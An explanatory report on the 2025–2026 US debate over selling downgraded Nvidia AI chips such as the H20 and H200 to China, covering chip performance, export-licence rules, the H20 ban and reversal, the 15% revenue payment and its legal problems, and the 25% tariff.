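# The 2025 debate over selling downgraded Nvidia AI chips to China

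## AI chips, export licences and the order of events

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, the California company that designs most of those chips, responded with weaker versions that complied with the rules, the last of which was the H20. In April 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump stopped sales of the H20 too. It allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. The debate over those decisions continued through 2026. By early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips it had licences for, and Congress was preparing its own limits.

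The reversals reflected a disagreement about how chip sales affect the American position in AI. The denial case is that withholding advanced chips from China holds back Chinese AI and so preserves an American lead. The lock-in case is that selling chips keeps Chinese and other foreign developers dependent on American hardware and software, while a ban would push them towards Chinese suppliers.

### What an AI chip does

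An AI chip does thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas the main processor in a laptop works through a few streams of more complex instructions very quickly. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. Drawing a picture requires calculating the colour of millions of points at the same time. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, needs similar arithmetic because it multiplies and adds numbers in very large tables. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in photographs.

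Computing power is the number of calculations that a chip, company or country can do in a given time. A buyer can increase it by getting faster chips or more chips, but a larger number of slow chips needs more electricity and networking equipment to do the same work.

AI developers need computing power for two jobs. An AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and the first job, training, sets their values. To train a language model, the computer runs text through the model, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its next guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. A single chip would take too long, so developers link thousands or tens of thousands of chips and run them together for weeks or months.

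Inference is running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the chips compute an answer to a user's request. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular service handles many millions of requests a day, so inference also fills large data centres. Training and inference are also less distinct than they were, because some newer training methods use inference to generate many attempts at a problem, and the developer's software then rewards the good ones.

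Training depends most on the speed of a chip's arithmetic and of the links between chips. Inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. A language model writes its answer one word at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each word. For example, a chip that moves 3.5 trillion bytes a second needs a fiftieth of a second to read a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. A single user can therefore get at most about 50 words a second, however fast the processor multiplies. Operators use much of the otherwise idle processor capacity by serving many users in the same pass through the parameters. A chip can therefore be slow at training but still good at inference, as the H20 was.

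The bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. China has difficulty making HBM, and it is in short supply everywhere. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to American regulators. Nvidia has no chip factories, so Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC manufacture the processors to its designs.

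The dispute involves two generations of Nvidia chips. The H20, H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. Nvidia launched the next generation, Blackwell, in the year to January 2025. Blackwell includes the B300 and the B30A, a model Nvidia proposed for China.

Nvidia's hold on the market rests on its systems and software as well as its fast chips. It sells entire data-centre systems, using its own networking equipment to join tens of thousands of GPUs so that they work as one computer. It has written software for its GPUs since 2006, when it introduced the programming platform CUDA, and by early 2025 it counted more than 5.9 million developers who used CUDA and its other tools. More than half of its engineers work on software. A competitor has to offer a good chip and also give customers a reason to move their code. In the United States, AMD sells rival GPUs, while Google's parent Alphabet,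 Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres. In China, Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu have their own designs. Even so, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS cites as the authority for its rules in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The act covers a first shipment out of the United States, a later shipment from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a foreign country. US rules also cover chips made in Taiwan,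 because those chips depend on American technology.

Many chips need no export licence. BIS publishes performance thresholds, and chips that exceed them need a licence for certain destinations, including China. Since October 2023, these chips have also needed a licence if the customer is headquartered in China, even when the data centre is elsewhere. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the thresholds in force at that time.

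If a licence is needed, the exporter, which may be Nvidia or a firm further down the supply chain such as a server maker or distributor, applies online. The application lists the product, quantity, buyer, final user and intended use. BIS then refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions. If the departments disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can ultimately reach the president. A 1995 executive order set this procedure, with a nominal limit of 90 days.

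Officials decide each application under the licensing policy that BIS has set for the product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review drops that presumption, and officials weigh each application on its facts and against any conditions in the rule. Exporters must apply for a licence under either policy, so Nvidia still could not ship an H200 to China without one after BIS moved the chip to case-by-case review in January 2026.

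The word "ban" can mislead here too, because the restrictions on Nvidia's chips have mostly been licence requirements. They worked as bans because no licences were granted. In early 2025 Nvidia reported that it had received none for its restricted chips in China, and that it understood its partners and customers had received none either. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it directly, before or without a general rule. In July 2023 Nvidia learned this way that some A100 and H100 sales to other regions, including parts of the Middle East, would need licences. The H20 ban of April 2025 also began with such a notice.

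An export licence permits a sale but does not require it. The customer can decline, the customer's government can object, and the seller can stop shipping even if its licences are valid. The rules still apply after a chip is exported. Diversion means moving a chip to a buyer or country that its licence does not cover, for instance when a dealer in a third country resells a server to a Chinese company.

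### Nvidia's revenue from China before the ban

In the year to 26 January 2025, the last full financial year before the H20 ban, China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's $130.5 billion in revenue. The share had fallen from 21% two years earlier and 17% one year earlier. Revenue from China nearly tripled over those two years, but revenue elsewhere grew faster.

These figures are based on customers' billing addresses, which can mislead. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue but less than 2% of shipments, because companies use it to centralise invoicing. Nvidia later switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated the earlier years. On this basis, *Segment Information* in Nvidia's following annual report puts revenue from China at $25 billion, or 19% of the total, in the year to January 2025. Press reports from 2025 generally use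 the 13% figure. The higher figure is probably the better guide to how much Nvidia depended on Chinese customers, though neither shows where the chips ended up.

Both totals also include products other than AI chips, such as graphics cards for games. Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, reports that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped $12 billion of H20 chips to China in 2024. That would be about 70% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue by billing address, or a little under half by headquarters. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban was imposed, roughly a tenth of its total revenue.

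### Order of events

The main decisions, from the first controls to the first days of December 2026, were as follows. Nvidia's filings and ABC News cover most of the official steps. TrendForce's *NVIDIA, AMD Make Historic Deal* (2025) relays *Financial Times* reporting on the August 2025 payment, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) covers the halt in shipments.

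| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the controls, which now also catch Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
| 9 April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to license the H20 |
| August 2025 | Nvidia obtains H20 licences and agrees to pay 15% of the revenue |
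| October 2025 | Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discuss chip purchases in South Korea |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% payment |
| January 2026 | BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| May 2026 | Chinese companies receive approval to buy the H200 |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill |
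| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia discloses that it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |
| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on remote access to chips in third countries takes effect |
| 3 December 2026 | The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backs the three bills |

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, disclosed the halt on a call with investors. She said sales of licensed Hopper products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters noted that she did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether they would resume. Kress had replaced co-founder Jensen Huang the week before the call, but he was chief executive again by 3 December, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee.

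The remote-access rule deals with Chinese companies that use American chips over a network without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

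The three bills were not yet law. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections when lawmakers first moved to attach the three bills to the defence bill in July. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, first supported them publicly in December, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote on 4 December that Scott's approval was the last the package needed before its release.

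## How Nvidia cut chips down to fit the rules

Nvidia designed its chips for China around whatever the American rules restricted at the time. In 2022 the rules covered a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and tightened the limits on computing speed. Nvidia then made the H20, reducing the computing speed without cutting the memory. After the April 2025 ban, the rules also covered memory bandwidth, and Nvidia prepared a model with slower memory.

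### The 2022 limits and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions, and scored 4,800 or more for arithmetic. The score was the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations.

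Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store a number. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit number, but a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Multiplying speed by bit length puts both speeds on one scale, so a chip reaches 4,800 with either 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. That gives it a score of 4,992, while the newer H100 scores about 15,800. Both chips also had links fast enough to meet the other condition.

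Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, according to Guru3D. For the H800, it cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used the chip. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI mostly does not. The chip's 16-bit speed matched the H100's, at 989 trillion operations a second.

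Chips have to exchange results at every step of training, so slow links leave the processors idle. DeepSeek worked around this by putting eight fast network cards in each server and avoiding tensor parallelism during training, a way of dividing the model that needs especially heavy traffic between chips. The slower links meant more engineering work and probably slower training, but DeepSeek's chips could still do arithmetic as fast as an H100.

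### The 2023 limits and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that chips its limits didn't cover could be nearly as capable for training AI models as the restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed from the test and introduced two measures that are still the basis of the rules.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the old arithmetic score with a stricter definition:

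TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The rule counts the multiply-and-add steps that make up most of the work in a neural network. It counts each step as two operations, as chip makers conventionally do, so the number on a datasheet can go directly into the formula. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the rule uses its highest score.

Nvidia's datasheets list both the H100 and the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in specially prepared tables of numbers. The rule counts operations without the shortcut, so the relevant speed is half the listed figure, or about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives both chips a TPP of about 15,800.

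Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, the same as the H100's.

The rule combines the two measures in two tiers:

| TPP | Outside the limits | Lower tier | Upper tier |
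|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any density | None | None |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Density under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | None | None | Any density |

Exporters needed a licence to sell upper-tier data-centre chips to China, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. For lower-tier chips, they could notify BIS and ship if the government did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fell outside both tiers unless their TPP reached 4,800, so most gaming cards were exempt.

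The A800 and H800 now fell in the upper tier on computing speed alone. Nvidia's replacement, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 line. At 8 bits the speed doubles to 296 trillion and the TPP is the same. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres. Dividing 2,368 by 814 gives a density of about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that TPP. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) also gives a density of 2.9 for the H20, and 19.4 for the H100.

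The H20's large size helped Nvidia comply with the performance density limit, because the chip's whole area counted even though Nvidia had disabled part of it. If the chip had the same processing power but were smaller than 740 square millimetres, it would have exceeded the limit. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports the reduction in cores relative to the top version of the H100. Removing 41% of the cores would leave 59% of the H100's AI processing power, but the H20 has only 15%, so Nvidia must also have slowed AI calculations in the remaining cores.

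*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller models, eight days before the new limits took effect.

BIS had written the limits to control chips for training, and they didn't cover memory or the links between chips. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice as fast as the H800's.

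### Training and inference on an H20

Matching the peak training speed of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s (989 divided by 148). A developer who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s, along with the extra servers, cables and electricity. The H20s would also cost more. Wccftech put the H20's early price at about $12,000, so nearly seven would cost about $80,000, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* prices one H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Real training runs do not reach peak speed on either chip, and the overhead of coordinating more chips would probably widen the gap.

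Reducing a chip's arithmetic speed slows training because the training text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of words at once. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory for all of those words, which keeps the processor busy. When a model writes an answer, the chip uses each fetched parameter for only one word per user, so it does less arithmetic per fetch.

Liu (2026) reports in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that, for each byte fetched from memory, an H20 can perform about 74 8-bit operations and an H100 about 590. If a task needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20's lower computing power hardly matters. When a version of DeepSeek's model runs on 16 H20s, writing answers for 64 users at once takes about 11 operations per byte, far below the H20's limit, while reading users' prompts takes around a thousand.

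The H20 is therefore well suited to writing replies, but not to reading prompts. Liu calculates that 16 H20s working at half their peak speed would need at least 256 milliseconds to read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sixteen H100s would need about 38 milliseconds. The difference is small for a chatbot that reads a short question and writes a long reply, but it matters more for a service that must read long documents or large amounts of code before answering.

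Memory bandwidth limits the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, which takes up 70 gigabytes, to about 57 tokens a second for a single user on an H20, 48 on an H100 and 69 on an H200. The H20's limit is 19% higher than the H100's, even though the H20 can do only 15% as much arithmetic per second.

The calculation assumes, among other simplifications, that the chip reads memory at full speed, which it rarely does. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran a smaller model for one user and found that an H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 reached 79%. The fixed delay of starting each small piece of work took up much of the H100's time. *RPU* (2026) reports 32% for a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s. An H20 has similar memory and probably loses time in the same way, so a user may not notice its 19% advantage.

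The chip also stores a running record of each conversation in memory and rereads it for every new token, so longer conversations add to the reading. The memory left for these records limits how many users a chip can serve. With the 70-gigabyte model loaded, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, an H100 has 10 and an H200 has 71. The H20 therefore has room for more of these records than the H100, regardless of either chip's speed.

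Other techniques raise the limit. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The DeepSeek model in Liu's example has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. This produces more than one token each time the large model's parameters are read, but it takes some extra arithmetic.

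### What tests have measured

Published tests confirm that the H20 is useful for inference, but not that it generally beats an H100. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one of Nvidia's new Chinese chips was over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. That figure is close to the H20's bandwidth advantage and may hold where memory is the only limit, but bandwidth matters less to companies that serve many users at once.

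The best test of the H20 in that setting comes from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), which describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs DeepSeek's R1 model. With 4,096-token prompts, each H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens and generated 5,700 output tokens a second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for H100 servers.

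The H100 servers were thus about three times as fast at reading and four times as fast at writing. The comparison favors them, because their prompts were only 2,000 tokens long and the engineers spread the work over 96 chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each H800 in DeepSeek's own service wrote an average of 1,850 tokens a second, against about 710 for each H20 at Ant. The conditions differ here too, but a gap of two and a half to four times is too large to be consistent with a general 20% lead for the H20, though it is smaller than the nearly sevenfold gap in arithmetic.

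Software can narrow the difference when the goal is speed for one user. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server with a later, 141-gigabyte version of the H20 wrote 271 tokens a second for a single user. The reported speed for the B300, a much more powerful Blackwell chip, was 383.7 tokens a second, or 1.42 times as fast. The engineers had tuned their software closely to the H20, and the comparison covers only one user at a time. Even so, a Chinese company with H20s could give a single user fast replies in 2026, nearly three years after Nvidia designed the chip.

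### The RTX Pro 6000D and the B30A

Earlier export rules had allowed the H20, but the April 2025 restrictions covered it and any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or link speed, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025). TrendForce expected Nvidia to respond with a weaker version of a Blackwell workstation card that used GDDR7, the memory in gaming cards, instead of high-bandwidth memory.

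Tom's Hardware puts the RTX Pro 6000D's memory bandwidth at about 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the limit of 1.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia has not published formal specifications, but Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* found 84 gigabytes of memory, down from 96 in the standard card, and 17% fewer cores. Running a 70-gigabyte model for a single user, the 6000D can generate at most about 20 tokens a second, roughly a third of the H20's maximum. Chinese companies showed little interest in it.

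Nvidia also proposed the B30A, which would have needed a licence. Press reports in 2025 described it as half of a B300, with one piece of silicon instead of two and about half the computing power. The B100, an earlier Blackwell chip that also has two pieces, provides a rough lower estimate. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the B100 at about 1,800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Half that rate would give the B30A a TPP of at least 14,400, six times the H20's.

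The table compares the chips. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations a second, without sparsity. The last column gives the single-user ceiling for a 70-gigabyte model. The B30A figures are estimated from the B100, and dashes mark values too uncertain to give.

| Chip | Generation | Speed | TPP | Density | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 80 | 3.35 | 48 |
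| H200 | Hopper | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 141 | 4.8 | 69 |
| H800 | Hopper | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 80 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H20 | Hopper | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 | 4.0 | 57 |
| B30A | Blackwell | 900 or more | 14,400 or more | – | – | about 4 | about 57 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Blackwell | – | – | – | 84 | 1.4 | 20 |

### What "downgraded" means

The word "downgraded" fits the H20 best. Its speed at AI arithmetic is 85% lower than the H100's, and it is weaker still at scientific work, performing about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second against the H100's 34 trillion. BIS had justified the 2022 controls partly by China's use of advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and such simulations commonly use 64-bit arithmetic. The H20 is poorly suited to them, but it is much more useful for serving a finished AI model to the public or for training models by having them generate many attempts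 at a problem.

The H200 is the same model Nvidia sold to American customers, not one cut down to fit the rules. It matches the H100's computing speed and has more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the upper limit set in 2023, so BIS had to write new performance limits in January 2026 before it could review H200 sales case by case. By then the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and officials who called it a lesser product were comparing it with Blackwell. The B30A would be weaker than a B300, but a customer could make up most of the difference by buying two.

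These comparisons are between single chips, but a country's computing power also depends on how many it buys. At about $12,000 each, the estimated $12 billion of H20s that Nvidia shipped to China in 2024 would be roughly a million chips. Together they would have the peak arithmetic speed for training of about 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.2 million H100s.

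## The H20 ban, its reversal and the payment for licences

The US government stopped the sale of the H20 in April 2025, although the chip still met every published American limit. The government notified Nvidia directly rather than having the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrite the limits. Investors learned of this six days later, when Nvidia filed an 8-K, the form American companies use to disclose important events between regular reports.

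### The notices of April 2025

According to Nvidia (2025), the American government told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes. Like the 2023 rules, the requirement also covered buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in one of those countries.

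The notice covered the H20 by name, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had covered neither feature. The filing includes no figures, but the notice probably covered chips with much less memory bandwidth than the filing suggests. The H20's memory moves 4.0 terabytes a second, while Nvidia later designed the RTX Pro 6000D to stay under a limit of 1.4 terabytes a second.

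The stated reason was the risk that someone might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer, or divert them to one. The H20 is very slow at the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific simulation, but the 2022 export rule also counted 32-bit arithmetic. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a total capacity of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Reaching the 64-bit threshold would take about 100,000 H20s. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 would reach the 32-bit threshold. By the estimates given earlier, Nvidia had shipped roughly a million H20s to China in 2024.

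In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld reported that the concern arose from the H20's fast links to other chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted the MI308, which AMD sold in China. Nvidia's filing describes a risk without identifying a particular supercomputer or buyer.

On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia could have sold its stock of H20s after a short pause, but now it had to assume that it would never sell many of them. On 15 April it forecast charges of up to $5.5 billion for the quarter ending 27 April, and its shares fell 6%.

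In May Nvidia booked a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and parts it had committed to buy. The charge was smaller than forecast because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. It did not include lost sales. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and Tech Edition (2025) reported that it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. The actual and expected losses total $10.5 billion of revenue in under four months, close to the estimated value of all H20 shipments to China in 2024. Nvidia could absorb the loss because its total revenue for the quarter of the ban was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier.

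### The July announcement and the August licences

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. BIS did not withdraw the April licence requirement, so Nvidia still had to apply.

Officials gave two main reasons for the reversal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a television interview the next day that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology, the lock-in argument. He also said the administration had included the H20 in its trade agreement with Beijing on magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the H20 restrictions as a bargaining chip that American negotiators had used in talks in Geneva and London.

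The magnets contain rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electric motors, cars and weapons. China processes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it introduced its own export licences for several of these metals, and American factories soon ran short. Fortune (2025) also described the H20 reversal as part of the truce in the trade war.

Neither reason concerned the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April. The H20 was still the same chip in July, with equally fast links. The administration may have decided that the original risk was small, or that it was worth accepting in exchange for magnets. Bessent's description fits the second explanation better, and it suggests that Beijing could expect to bargain over other chip controls too.

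The first licences came in August. Fortune (2025) dated them to July, but Nvidia's filings consistently give August and are the better evidence. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that the Commerce Department issued licences on 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. It also revealed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to hand over part of their Chinese revenue.

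### The 15% arrangement

Under the arrangement, Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would pay the same share of its MI308 revenue. Unnamed people first described the arrangement, and Trump confirmed it at a press conference on 11 August. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down to 15%. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, quotes him as saying he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something" in return for the licences.

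The president had called the payment the price of the licences, but Nvidia described the deal more cautiously. In a filing at the end of August, quoted by Capital Brief, the company said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue and that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. It also warned investors that such a request could expose it to litigation. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

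The evidence for the main claims about the reversal and the payment is uneven:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The government cited a supercomputer risk in April | Nvidia's 8-K filing |
| The government promised licences in July | Nvidia's public announcement |
| The H20 was part of the bargain over magnets | Lutnick and Bessent, speaking on the record |
| The first licences came in August | Nvidia's quarterly and annual filings |
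| They came two days after Huang met Trump | *Financial Times* report |
| Trump wanted payment in return for the licences | Unnamed sources at first, then Trump himself |
| The licences did not contain the payment | An unnamed BIS official |

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2025 that there was still no regulation. Fortune reported that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China that quarter. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then. Sales under the August licences had reached about $60 million by the end of the financial year in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

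Fifteen per cent of $60 million is $9 million. Nvidia does not mention a payment where it reports the $60 million in sales, or where it describes the same licences in its report for the quarter to July 2026. The company may have paid and considered the sum too small to disclose, but more probably the government never set up a way to collect it. The same percentage of the $8 billion in quarterly sales that Nvidia had expected to lose would have been $1.2 billion a quarter.

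As far as the public record shows, the government also did not later turn the 15% payment into a regulation. In January 2026 it put a payment into law, but at a different rate, in a different legal form and for more powerful chips.

### Two legal objections

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court reads the clause broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives the main precedents. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents for exported goods, because every shipment needs one. It also rejected taxes on marine insurance for export cargoes. But it allowed a tax on the entire net income of a company that mostly exported, because the tax did not single out exports.

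A charge on revenue from one country looks much more like the forbidden taxes than the permitted one. The Tax Policy Center said the 15% charge was in effect an export tax, whatever the companies and the administration called it.

The government can charge exporters for a service, such as inspecting their cargo, if the charge matches the cost, but it would have trouble using that exception here. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because the fee had the marks of a tax. Congress had based that fee on the value of the cargo, and the 15% also rose with the value of the sale, although reviewing a licence for $1 billion of chips does not cost BIS a thousand times as much as reviewing one for $1 million.

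The second objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Several former officials cited this passage to Export Compliance Daily when they questioned the deal. In a letter published in September 2025, members of Congress raised both objections (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

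The best defence against the constitutional objection is that TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so if Nvidia ships it straight to China, the chip is not exported from an American state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group critical of the deal, accepted that this would weaken the constitutional case. Dong notes that some court decisions support this narrow reading of the Constitution, although the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The defence does not apply to the statute, which bars fees for licences wherever the goods are shipped from.

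Another defence is that the companies volunteered a share of their revenue, which the licences did not require, so BIS charged no fee. Reason (2025) wrote that the arrangement looked plainly unconstitutional but might technically survive in court. The phrase "in connection with" weakens this defence because it covers more than conditions printed on a licence. Trump's account of the bargain makes the connection hard to deny, and a company that cannot sell without a licence has little freedom to refuse.

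Dong adds an objection that does not depend on either text. Only Congress can impose taxes. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court distinguished a fee for a service from a charge that raises general revenue. An agency needs clear permission from Congress to impose a charge of the second kind. Trump presented the payment as money for the country and did not mention the cost of processing the licences.

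No court ruled on the 15% payment. Judging by the arguments, the statute was a bigger problem for the government than the Constitution, because the government's best constitutional defence did not answer the statutory objection.

### The 25% charge as an import tariff

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. This time the administration published legal instruments. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, and a day later BIS issued its new licensing rule. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because the licences require an independent laboratory to test them in the United States before Nvidia can export them, so they must first be imported.

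The route for an H200 has four steps:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the seller ships it to the United States.
2. The importer pays customs 25% of the chip's value.
3. The laboratory checks that the chip stays within the performance limits in the rule.
4. The exporter sends the chip to China under a BIS licence.

The tariff mostly does not apply to American buyers. The proclamation exempts chips for data centres in the United States, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add further exemptions. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the target as chips not intended for use in the United States.

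Customs normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods when the importer re-exports them, a system known as drawback. Drawback would have returned nearly all the tariff on an H200 bound for China, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation rules it out for these chips. This exclusion is strong evidence that the tariff was aimed at re-exported chips.

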